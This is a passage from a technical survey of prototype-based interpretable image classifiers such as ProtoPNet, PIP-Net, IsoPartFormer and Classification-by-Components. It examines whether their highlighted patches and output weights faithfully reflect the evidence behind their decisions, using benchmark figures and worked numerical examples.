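averaged over all positions, where *z*′ and *z*″ are the vectors of prototype scores for the same patch in the two copies. With two prototypes, the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a dot product of 0.74 and a loss of 0.30. If the second vector were (0.1, 0.9), the loss would be 1.71. Two identical vectors of (0.5, 0.5) still have a loss of 0.69, so the network also has to commit each patch to one prototype.

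The network could reduce this loss to zero by assigning every patch in every image to a single prototype. To prevent that, another term adds up each prototype's highest scores over a batch of images and takes −log(tanh(total)). The penalty is 4.6 for a total of 0.01, 0.27 for a total of 1 and almost nothing for a total of 10. Every prototype therefore has to appear somewhere in the batch, but common ones such as sky can appear more often than others. Training on the class labels begins after ten passes through the data, with both terms still in place.

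Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and checked how often they contained the same bird part, using the part locations marked in CUB. On test photographs, the average was 46% for ProtoPNet, 65% for PIP-Net with a ResNet50 encoder, and 93% for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt, a newer encoder. PIP-Net also classified CUB photographs more accurately, at 82.0% with ResNet50 and 84.3% with ConvNeXt, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. On PartImageNet, a set of more varied photographs in 158 classes, PIP-Net's accuracy was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

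The paired views only partly explain why the prototypes are more consistent. After pretraining alone, the figure was 60% with ConvNeXt but 29% with ResNet50, well below ProtoPNet's. Much of the consistency came from training on class labels, and changing the encoder made a larger difference than switching from ProtoPNet to PIP-Net with ResNet50. *OPAL* (2026) points out that the method also complicates training, because it needs two stages and two extra loss terms.

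An independent comparison supports the claim that PIP-Net is more stable. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using augmentations that included colour changes. They then altered the test images with changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, plus noise, blur and JPEG compression, all applied together. PIP-Net's matches changed the least in both strength and position. But the compression, at 90% quality, was much milder than the 20% quality Hoffmann and colleagues used, and the noise was not designed to mislead the network.

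Stability under these changes is only part of what people mean by similarity. Both views come from the same photograph, so the alignment loss never compares one bird's beak with another's, or a beak with a twig. It can train the network to treat a patch and a recoloured copy of it as similar, but it does not directly stop two different things from sharing a prototype. Nauta and Seifert accordingly say that human perception of similarity enters PIP-Net only indirectly, through the choice of alterations. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users often find PIP-Net prototypes that don't represent a clear concept. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype meant from one image, but then found that the nearest training patch showed something else.

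## Whether the highlighted patch supplied the evidence

The match score comes from a single position in the encoder's grid, but the feature vector there can carry information from anywhere in the photograph. A box may therefore be drawn around a bird's head when the evidence came from the wing or the background. Researchers call this leakage. A user who sees the box will assume that the match came from the pixels inside it, and some designers assume the same. *OPAL*, for instance, calls the patch at the highest-scoring position the "exact evidence" behind the score.

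### How much of the image one position covers

The receptive field of a position is the region of the input that can affect its value. In a convolutional network, each layer computes every output from a small window of the previous layer's outputs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with 2-by-2 windows. Each first-layer output depends on four pixels. Each second-layer output depends on four first-layer outputs whose windows overlap, so it depends on nine pixels in a 3-by-3 square.

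Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width of the field after any number of layers:

1 + Σₗ (*k*ₗ − 1) × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₗ₋₁

Here *k*ₗ is the width of the window in layer *l*, and *s*ₗ is its stride, which is how far the window moves between outputs. Three layers with windows 3 wide and a stride of 1 have a field of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. With a stride of 2, the field is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels, and five such layers have a field of 63 pixels.

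The accompanying *receptive field* library lists a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet50, with neighbouring positions 32 pixels apart. ProtoPNet's photographs are only 224 pixels wide. By Araujo and colleagues' formulas, the leftmost position's field starts 239 pixels beyond the photograph's left edge and ends past its right edge, and the rightmost position's field also covers the full width. Each of the 49 positions can therefore depend on every pixel.

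The pixels don't all have equal influence, though. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off from the centre in a roughly Gaussian shape, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. This happens because central pixels reach the output by more paths. In the example with seven pixels, the path counts are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, so if all weights are equal, the middle pixel has seven times the influence of a pixel at either end. This concentration of influence is the best argument for drawing a box around the matching position, but how much evidence comes from farther away depends on what the network has learned.

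Vision transformers have no such built-in preference for nearby pixels. Each self-attention layer updates a patch's vector with a weighted average of information from all the patches, so a single layer gives every position access to the whole image. If each layer kept 90% of a patch's own content and took the other 10% from elsewhere, only about 28% of the vector after 12 layers would have stayed with its own patch throughout. Real models have learned weights, so the true share varies.

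Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured how much information leaks between parts of the same object. They divided each bird into parts, combined the feature vectors within each part, and trained a simple classifier on each part to predict attributes such as beak colour. With DINOv3, a pretrained vision transformer, the wing's vectors predicted attributes of the head almost as well as the head's own vectors did.

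The colours of a bird's body parts are also naturally correlated, so a wing can hold clues about the head without any leakage. To separate the two effects, Aniraj and colleagues compared these results with those from an encoder that processes each part separately. The correct part had a larger advantage with that encoder, so natural correlations cannot be the whole explanation.

### Enlarging a coarse map

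ProtoPNet's software makes its picture by enlarging the similarity map, using only the map's 49 scores. Two encoders that produce the same scores therefore get the same highlighted box, even if one of them uses pixels in a different corner of the photograph.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove with a small example that the highlighted patch can miss the evidence completely. The input is a 3-by-3 image, black except for a white pixel in the top left corner. The network has two layers, and every output copies the value in the top left of its window. The first layer moves the white value to the middle of the grid. The second has a stride of 2 and moves it to the bottom right of a 2-by-2 output. Enlarging that output to the size of the image highlights the bottom right, although the only pixel that mattered is in the top left.

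Nobody would want such a network, and the example doesn't show how far off the boxes are in real networks. To find out, researchers have to change pixels and see what happens to the match.

### Changing pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether the highlighted patch supplied the evidence in four designs trained on CUB. For each test photograph, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of pixels on its enlarged map. An algorithm then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower the prototype's score as far as possible. If all the evidence lay inside the box, the score would not change.

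They measured three effects, each averaged over the test photographs:

- Location change is 1 minus the area shared by the old and new boxes, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If a box moves sideways by a tenth of its width, the location change is 1 − 0.9/1.1, or 18%.
- Activation change is the drop in the prototype's highest score, as a share of the original. A drop from 6.0 to 4.5 is 25%.
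- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from wrong species that now score higher than this one.

The supplement gives these results for ordinary training:

| Design | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
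| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |

ProtoPNet's best match lost almost a quarter of its score although every pixel in the box stayed the same. The figures are worst cases found by searching for them. The limit on each change was 0.4, which is probably much harsher than Hoffmann and colleagues' limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. The figures therefore show how much the rest of the photograph can influence a match, which may be more than it usually does.

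TesNet, which scores matches with a dot product instead of a distance, changed least on all three measures, although ProtoPool lost less accuracy. Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without the loss terms that shape its feature space, and it stayed about as stable. They suggest that this stability comes mainly from the dot product.

The sharp peak of ProtoPNet's formula may explain part of the gap in activation change, but it can't explain the gap in rank change. ProtoPNet's score always falls as distance grows, so ranking its prototypes by score gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

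The encoder also matters. The ProtoPNet in the table uses ResNet-34. With VGG16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet's activation change was 7.0%.

Sacha and colleagues also tried two remedies during training. The first runs an image through the network a second time with everything outside the top 10% blanked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. The extra run makes training about 40% longer. The second covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in each of half the training images, which adds almost no time.

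With both remedies, ProtoPNet's location change on CUB fell to 8.5%, its activation change to 1.7% and its rank change to 1.6, while accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76%. The random rectangles alone achieved much of this, with changes of 16.7%, 5.0% and 1.8, and they raised accuracy to 78.6%. But on a dataset of car photographs, the rectangles alone left ProtoPNet's activation change at 28%, and only the slower remedy reduced it to below 2%. On CUB, ProtoPool barely improved with both remedies.

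These remedies train a network to rely less on distant pixels, but every position can still depend on the whole image. A stronger search might also find changes that this one missed.

### Tracing the score back to the pixels

A more accurate picture has to account for the encoder. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it. They tested two methods that trace the highest score back through the encoder to the pixels.

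SmoothGrads calculates how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel, averages this over ten noisy copies of the image, and multiplies the result by the pixel's value. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) divides the score among the units that contributed to it, then divides each unit's share among the units before it, and so on back to the pixels. With either method, the user sees a patch drawn around the top 2% of pixels.

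Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the methods by blacking out the pixels that each one ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, and measuring how much of the match's score remained at the same position. A lower remaining score is better, because the score should fall sharply when the match loses the pixels it depends on. These are the averages for matches in test photographs.

| Network and data | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random pixels |
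|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped CUB | 71% | 66% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 95% | 82% | 65% | 98% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 84% | 71% | 97% |

Enlarging the map was the worst of the three methods every time, and for ProtoTree on CUB it was barely better than choosing pixels at random. The differences were smallest for ProtoPNet on CUB, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph, so even a poor method will pick pixels on it.

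An inaccurate highlight can make a network look more biased than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted the test patches that had less than 5% of their area on the bird. For ProtoTree, the share was 51.9% with the enlarged map, 14.5% with SmoothGrads and 0.5% with PRP. The enlarged map made half of the matches seem to depend on the background, when nearly all depended at least partly on the bird. Nauta and colleagues' example of a green leaf that separated catbirds from terns is therefore worth checking with another method.

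A picture can also hide evidence that the network did use. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's pictures hid a network's reliance on an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark, that appeared mainly in one class.

Although every pixel can affect a match, a small area sometimes accounts for most of it. Xu-Darme and colleagues used PRP to delete pixels from the photographs that prototypes came from. ProtoPNet with ResNet50 lost 80% of the score before 2% of the image was gone, while ProtoTree lost that much at around 7%. They take this as a sign that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on a larger area. The difference could also come from the scoring formulas, since ProtoPNet's score peaks sharply where a prototype is compared with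 its own photograph, and even a slight change there lowers it a lot.

### Attributions with stated guarantees

Wolf and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by listing properties that a faithful division of credit among pixels should have. Three of them cause trouble for ProtoPNet's pictures:

- Completeness: the credits add up to the change in the output. The values on an enlarged map don't, because the score belongs to only one position.
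- Dummy: a pixel with no influence gets no credit. In the 3-by-3 example, a black pixel with no influence gets the most.
- Sensitivity: a pixel that changes the output gets some credit. Cutting the map off at the top 5% gives no credit to other pixels that had an effect.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, have all the listed properties. The method adds pixels to a blank image one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. A pixel's credit is the average change it makes over every possible order. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, and the score is 0 with neither, 1 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 6 with both. A adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its credit is 2.5. B adds 2 or 5, so its credit is 3.5, and the two credits add up to 6.

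A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and far too many orders to try. Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, therefore approximates the Shapley values, which takes about 90 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The guarantees apply to exact Shapley values, so they hold for ProtoPFaith only as far as the approximation is accurate. The credits also depend on what counts as a blank pixel, the same choice that affects erasure tests. Finally, the method needs a ProtoPNet with the logarithm removed from its score, because the logarithm breaks linearity, another of the properties.

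In the ProtoPFaith paper's own deletion test on CUB, removing pixels in ProtoPFaith's order had thousands of times the effect of removing them in the order given by ProtoPNet's map. That gap is far larger than the one Xu-Darme and colleagues found between the methods they compared. The two tests used different networks, measured different quantities and removed pixels differently, so the factor shouldn't be read as a general measure of how wrong the boxes are.

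In ProtoPFaith's pictures, a prototype appears to draw on most of the photograph. For birds, they highlight the head and body along with large areas of background. In a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, ProtoPNet's maps placed almost all the prototypes in the background, while ProtoPFaith's highlighted parts of the lungs, the heart and the spine. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that these pictures are harder to interpret and leave no patch to crop out. A user would get a more accurate account of which pixels mattered but lose the simple comparison of two patches that made prototype networks appealing.

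### Encoding each region alone

Another option is to keep information from other regions out of the feature vector. Ullah and Zia's skin cancer system did this by encoding each segment of an image separately. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) used the same idea to test existing classifiers, all of which had vision transformers as encoders. For each region that a classifier's explanation refers to, they passed only that region's patches through the encoder. If the region supplied the evidence, the classifier should still work.

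The test covered three prototype networks and three related designs. PDiscoFormer divides an object into parts without labels for their locations, and a 2025 method by Zhu and colleagues builds part prototypes from the features of a pretrained encoder. Sum-of-Parts (SOP) already encodes groups of patches separately. These are the accuracies on CUB.

| Classifier | Original | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
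|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

When the regions were isolated, accuracy fell by 33 points for both PDiscoFormer and Zhu and colleagues' method, 40 for ProtoPNet, 48 for ProtoPFormer and 82 for ProtoViT, which was left close to guessing. Some of this loss may have nothing to do with leakage, because the encoders had never been trained on fragments of images. The last column helps account for this by showing accuracy after Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer recovered nearly all of its accuracy, so its parts contain most of the evidence needed for classification. The three prototype networks stayed 29 to 67 points below their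 original accuracy.

The size of the regions also matters. ProtoViT's prototypes match only a few small patches, which may not show enough of a bird to identify it. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT the larger parts from their own method, its accuracy rose to 44.8%. The small patches make ProtoViT's explanations look precise, but they seem too small to support its decisions.

They also tested for leakage by removing parts of the photographs. They measured how much a region's credit changes when everything else is removed, and how much credit remains when only that region is removed. For example, if a head's credit is 4.0 in the full photograph, 3.0 when everything else is removed and 3.4 when only the head is removed, the change is 25% and the remainder is 85%. The table gives averages over 200 test photographs, with removed pixels replaced by the mean colour.

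| Classifier | Change when all else is removed | Credit left when the region is removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20.7% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
| SOP | 1.7% | 11.6% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.94 |

In the individual examples that Tomczyk and colleagues illustrate, existing models still gave a part 75 to 95% of its credit after the researchers masked it. They conclude that this credit must come from the rest of the image, but some of it might be present for any image, even a blank one. ProtoViT's figures offer some support for this, because its credit hardly changes whether one removes the region or everything else.

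A control experiment makes leakage the better explanation in at least one case. Tomczyk and colleagues designed IsoPartFormer to encode every part in isolation. When they let the same model use full attention, the credit left after removing a part rose from 5.9% to 86.0%.

The rank correlation compares the contribution an explanation assigns to each part with the actual effect of removing that part. A value of 1 means the two rank the parts in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. No existing classifier scored above 0.34. SOP scored lowest despite having very little leakage. It chooses new groups of patches for each image, so removing one group may well change the others, and the assigned contributions would then predict little about the effect of removal.

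### A classifier built from isolated parts

IsoPartFormer first separates the object from its background and assigns each patch of the object to one of six parts, which it learns without labels such as "head" or "wing". The encoder then processes each part separately, with positions measured from that part's centre, and averages the part's vectors into one.

Some evidence comes from a combination of parts, such as a dark head with a pale wing. The network therefore also computes a vector for each of the 15 pairs of parts by passing the two parts together through the encoder's last few layers. The vectors for the individual parts do not change.

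Each class has a learned prototype for every part and every pair. A part *k* adds this amount to the score of class *c*:

*s* × *w*ₖ × (cos(*f*ₖ, *P*) − 1)

where *f*ₖ is the part's vector, *P* is the prototype of class *c* for that part, *w*ₖ is the share of the object's area that the part covers, and *s* is a learned scale. A perfect match adds 0 and anything else subtracts from the score. Pairs have a similar term, divided by the number of pairs instead of weighted by area. The class score is exactly the sum of all these terms.

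Suppose *s* is 20 and the head covers 20% of the bird. If the cosine is 0.9 for one species and 0.6 for another, the head adds −0.4 to the first species' score and −1.6 to the second's, which favours the first by 1.2. The explanation lists such differences for each part and pair, comparing the predicted class with the average of the next three.

On CUB, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention. Across three datasets and two encoder sizes, isolation lowered scores by 0.7 to 3.2 points. IsoPartFormer averaged 94.3% over 11 datasets, slightly above the 93.7% of the best existing method, by Zhu and colleagues, with its leakage intact. But IsoPartFormer's main version has a larger encoder than theirs. With an encoder of the same size, it averaged 93.0%, slightly below their method, though it was still ahead on CUB.

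Building the model in steps showed where leakage comes from. A version with a frozen encoder and full attention had an accuracy of 89.9% and a rank correlation of 0.53. Isolating its parts raised the correlation to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-tuning the finished model with full attention gave the highest accuracy, 92.6%, but lowered the correlation to 0.31. Ordinary training for accuracy apparently made the parts depend more on the rest of the image.

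Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced one part of a bird with the same part from another species. On the fine-grained datasets, such as birds and cars, the new part's term indicated the class that part came from in 57 to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

IsoPartFormer is faithful to regions by construction, because it computes each part's vector only from that part's pixels. However, it finds the parts using features from an encoder that processes the whole object. A change to the background or the tail could therefore move the boundary of the head and so change the head's vector.

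The weight *w*ₖ also depends on the rest of the bird. Suppose the head covers 20 patches out of 100, and a branch then hides 30 patches of the wing. The head now covers 20 of the 70 visible patches, so its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.29. In the example above, its contribution in favour of the first species would grow from 1.2 to 1.7, although the head itself had not changed. By Tomczyk and colleagues' own formula, only the comparison in each term depends solely on the patches credited with that term, although they state that the whole term does.

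The regions are also large. With six parts per object, a part covers a sixth of the bird on average and a pair covers a third. The guarantee places the evidence somewhere in that area, but doesn't narrow it to a smaller feature such as the beak or the ring around the eye. A pair's term also can't be divided exactly between its two parts.

Isolating the parts rules out the wing as a source of the head's score, but the encoder is as opaque as before within each part. We still can't tell whether the head matched because of its shape, its colour or a trace of JPEG compression, which would be present in every part.

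The link between the prototypes and the training examples shown to the user is also less secure than in ProtoPNet, because Tomczyk and colleagues describe no projection step. The user sees similar parts from training images of the predicted class, and the exact sum does not measure how close those parts are to the prototypes.

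## How similarity scores are added up into a decision

The output layer multiplies each prototype's similarity score by a weight for each class and adds up the results. Suppose an image matches a prototype of class A with a similarity of 0.9 and a prototype of class B with a similarity of 0.3. If the weights are 1 and 4, the matches contribute 0.9 to A and 1.2 to B, so the network predicts B. A user who sees only the best match will see the prototype of A. This cannot happen in LVQ, which always predicts the class of the nearest prototype.

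### Free weights

Saralajew and colleagues compared 13 deep prototype networks and found that most are RBF networks on top of an encoder. They trace the design back to LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits. Like the original RBF network, most of these designs put few limits on the output weights. A high score or a large weight therefore has no fixed meaning, and a poor match with a large weight can outweigh a good match. Saralajew and colleagues think this is why so few researchers have used RBF networks for interpretability.

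The evidence comes from PIP-Net, which isn't strictly an RBF network because it scores patches with normalised dot products. But the fault is in the output layer and doesn't depend on the kind of unit that comes before it. Nauta and colleagues describe that layer as a scoring sheet, on which each prototype found in the image adds points to a class. They argue that this direct link between prototypes and classes prevents unfaithful explanations. The layer's weights cannot be negative, but they have no upper limit.

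In a PIP-Net trained on CUB, the average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. With these weights, a match of 0.5 adds 7.05 points to the blue jay's score, while a match of 0.8 adds only 6.96 to the green jay's. The averages alone don't prove that the network favours blue jays, since a class with fewer prototypes may need larger weights to reach the same total.

Clearer evidence comes from a photograph of a fish crow that PIP-Net misclassified as a common raven. The best match was to a feather prototype that correctly pointed to a crow, but a weaker match to a hooked beak, typical of ravens, had a larger weight and decided the outcome.

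Unequal weights can still be sensible. Many birds have black feathers, so even a perfect match to one barely helps identify the species, while a faint sign of a rare feature may help a lot. But an explanation that gives only the similarities doesn't show how much each match counted toward the decision. A list of every similarity, weight and product would be faithful, even in the crow example.

Rudin, a co-author of ProtoPNet, claims that interpretable models give faithful explanations. That claim is therefore true of the complete sum, but not necessarily of the few prototypes that a user sees. Rudin makes a similar point about heatmaps, which can be correct and still leave out so much that they make no sense. Rudin also warns against showing only the evidence for the correct class, because the evidence for another class may look just as good.

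Saralajew and colleagues say it is misleading to call deep prototype networks interpretable. They consider such networks at most partially interpretable, and only when the output layer is well designed.

### Classification-by-Components

Their remedy is an output layer called Classification-by-Components (CBC), a revision of a 2019 design. A component is a stored pattern that, unlike most prototypes, does not belong to a class. Three numbers determine what component *k* contributes to class *c*, all between 0 and 1:

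- The detection probability *d*ₖ is how strongly the component appears in the image. With local units, it is exp(−distance/σₖ).
- The requiredness *r*ₖ is 1 if the class needs the component to be present and 0 if it needs the component to be absent.
- The prior *b*ₖ is the component's share of the decision for that class. The priors for each class add up to 1.

Training learns the requiredness and the priors separately for each class. The probability for class *c* is then

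Σₖ *b*ₖ [*r*ₖ*d*ₖ + (1 − *r*ₖ)(1 − *d*ₖ)]

The bracket measures how well the image matches the class. It is high if the image contains a required component or lacks an unwanted one. Here is how a fish crow might score for its own species, with invented numbers.

| Component | Detection | Requiredness | Agreement | Prior | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth throat feathers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
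| Hooked beak | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Black plumage | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.78. If the raven has the same priors but the opposite requirements for throat and beak, it scores 0.22. Black plumage has a requiredness of 0.5, so it adds 0.05 to both species no matter how strongly the network detects it.

The hooked beak contributes 0.4 − 0.4*d*, a constant plus a negative weight times the detection *d*. CBC therefore computes a weighted sum, as an RBF network does, but limits the weights. ProtoPNet also allows negative weights, which lower the score when a prototype is present, although its designers consider this reasoning unintuitive. CBC's probability model includes evidence from absence.

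The 2019 version also allowed a class to ignore a component, and divided the result by the total importance of the components the class used. Shrinking all of a class's reasoning probabilities by the same factor therefore left its output unchanged, so a class could reach a probability of 1 with almost no evidence. Training also often settled on poor solutions. In one model for handwritten digits, the learned reasoning for 4, 5, 8 and 9 was almost identical, so the network was close to guessing among them. The revised version removes the option to ignore a component and uses the priors for that purpose instead.

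Since the priors add up to 1, a class can no longer gain an advantage by increasing all its weights. Its probability reaches 1 only if every component with a share in the decision agrees perfectly. But a weaker match can still contribute more than a stronger one. If class A's component has a prior of 0.2 and class B's has a prior of 0.8, the matches of 0.9 and 0.3 from the opening example contribute 0.18 and 0.24. Users of CBC therefore need to see the priors as well as the matches.

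### Why absence matters

To test CBC on photographs, Saralajew and colleagues kept PIP-Net's ConvNeXt encoder and pretraining but replaced its output layer. They also changed the training objective to require the correct class's probability to exceed that of every other class by at least 0.025. Another version allowed only positive evidence but kept the limit on the weights.

| Model | CUB | Cars | Pets |
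|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 88.9% | 87.2% |
| ProtoViT | 85.8% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| CBC | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| CBC, positive evidence only | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |

A thought experiment in the paper helps explain the collapse in the last row. Suppose classes A and B share nine features, and A also has a tenth. If the weights for each class add up to 1 and only presence counts, a photograph of A contains every feature that counts towards either class. Both classes then score 1, whatever the weights. If the absence of the tenth feature can also count towards B, and each class has ten equal weights, a photograph of A scores 1 for A and 0.9 for B, while a photograph of B scores 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

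Free weights can solve the same problem without using the absence of features. If each feature of A has a weight of 1 and each feature of B has a weight of 1.05, a photograph of A scores 10 for A and 9.45 for B, while a photograph of B scores 9 for A and 9.45 for B. Some of the unevenness in PIP-Net's weights may therefore be useful.

Saralajew and colleagues attribute CBC's gain over PIP-Net to evidence from absence. The last row shows that CBC needs this evidence once its weights are limited, but PIP-Net reached 84.3% without it. They also report that CBC with a ResNet50 encoder rarely used absence, yet still beat the matching PIP-Net by 83.3% to 82.0% on birds and 92.7% to 86.5% on cars. The new training objective may account for part of the gain.

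The explanations are easiest to follow in a small CBC that has no encoder and compares 7-by-7-pixel patches of handwritten digits with stored components. It learned two ways to recognise a seven, although the training labels didn't distinguish them. For the American style, the evidence is the upper right corner and the absence of circles, which helps rule out a nine. For the European style, the bar across the middle is also evidence.

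With an encoder, the explanations are less clear. CBC recognised a vermilion flycatcher partly by the absence of a cardinal's broad beak, which makes sense. It recognised a cardinal partly by the absence of water, because the cardinals in CUB are often photographed away from the coast. This explanation faithfully describes a shortcut, but it is hard to illustrate because a missing feature has no patch to box. In a photograph of a fish crow, the largest piece of evidence for "raven" came from a component that Saralajew and colleagues could not interpret. CBC still classified the bird as a fish crow because many other components counted towards that class.

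### The cost of the constraint

Saralajew and colleagues also trained networks without an encoder on MNIST. The RBF and CBC networks had 20 centres or components, and generalized LVQ had two prototypes per digit. "Under attack" is the share of test images that a network still classified correctly after a standard set of attacks searched for changes of size up to 1 that would cause a misclassification. "Certified" is the share for which a mathematical bound rules out any such change.

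| Network | Accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RBF network | 92.2% | 61.9% | – |
| CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| CBC trained for robustness | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| RBF with limited weights, positive evidence only | 77.3% | 57.7% | 0.7% |
| CBC, 2019 version | 81.8% | 62.0% | – |
| Generalized LVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |

The certificate works because moving an input by a distance *r* can multiply or divide a detection of exp(−distance/σ) by at most *e*^(*r*/σ). If a network uses only positive evidence and gives the correct class a score of *p* and its closest rival a score of *q*, the decision cannot change while *r* is below (σ/2) ln(*p*/*q*). For *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.2 and σ = 1, this limit is 0.55.

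The networks in the table use squared distances, for which the bound is looser. With ordinary distances, 35.0% of images were certified safe for the CBC trained for robustness, compared with 32.4% for generalized LVQ, but the CBC's accuracy was only 83.7%. For the basic CBC, the true share of safe images is between the certified 0.2% and the 68.1% that survived the attacks.

CBC was less accurate than the plain RBF network on unaltered digits (87.4% against 92.2%) but more accurate under attack. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the constraint that makes the network interpretable also makes it generalise less well. But results in their appendix suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on training. When all components in each network shared one width, a CBC trained with one setting of the robustness objective reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for a plain RBF network.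 That CBC had almost no certified robustness (0.5%).

The 10-point gap between CBC and the positive-only network is also hard to interpret, because the two had different training objectives. When both used the robustness objective, the gap was 2.0 points with separate widths and 0.8 with a shared width.

These results fit Rudin's argument that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict. Rudin's main examples involve tables of meaningful measurements rather than images. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions by much more than that.

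Local units were harder to train than the new output layer. Sometimes a component stopped learning before it reached a useful position because its width had become too small. To prevent this, Saralajew and colleagues chose the starting width so that a distance one standard deviation above the average gives a detection of 0.01, but some components still failed. When they put exponential units on top of a deep encoder, they could not train the network reliably. Amirian and Schwenker replaced the Gaussian in their network because of a related problem.

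The CBC that reached 87.8% on CUB therefore uses PIP-Net's normalised dot products. Its success shows that an output layer with limited weights can work on top of a deep encoder, but not that local units can.

### What would guarantee the decision

Even with sensible weights, a few prototypes may not be enough to determine the class. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* shows this with numbers for its two penguin classes.

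| Prototype | Score in photo 1 | Score in photo 2 | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The first photograph scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. The second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor. An explanation that shows only the best match would show a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8, for both photographs.

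A set of facts about an image's similarity scores is a sufficient explanation of the model's prediction if every image for which those facts hold must get the same class. The explanation is minimal if removing any one fact would make it insufficient.

We can find scores that guarantee the prediction for the first photograph by listing them from the highest down. If the list contains only the royal's beak, every other score could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case for "royal", the crest scores 0 and the other three prototypes score 8, which gives 216 for emperor and 120 for royal. Adding the second-highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, limits the remaining scores to 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so these two scores guarantee the prediction. The second score is evidence for emperor, so an explanation that showed only evidence for the predicted class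 would leave it out.

The same paper applies this method to ProtoPNets trained on several datasets. These are the average numbers of prototypes needed.

| Dataset | All images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |

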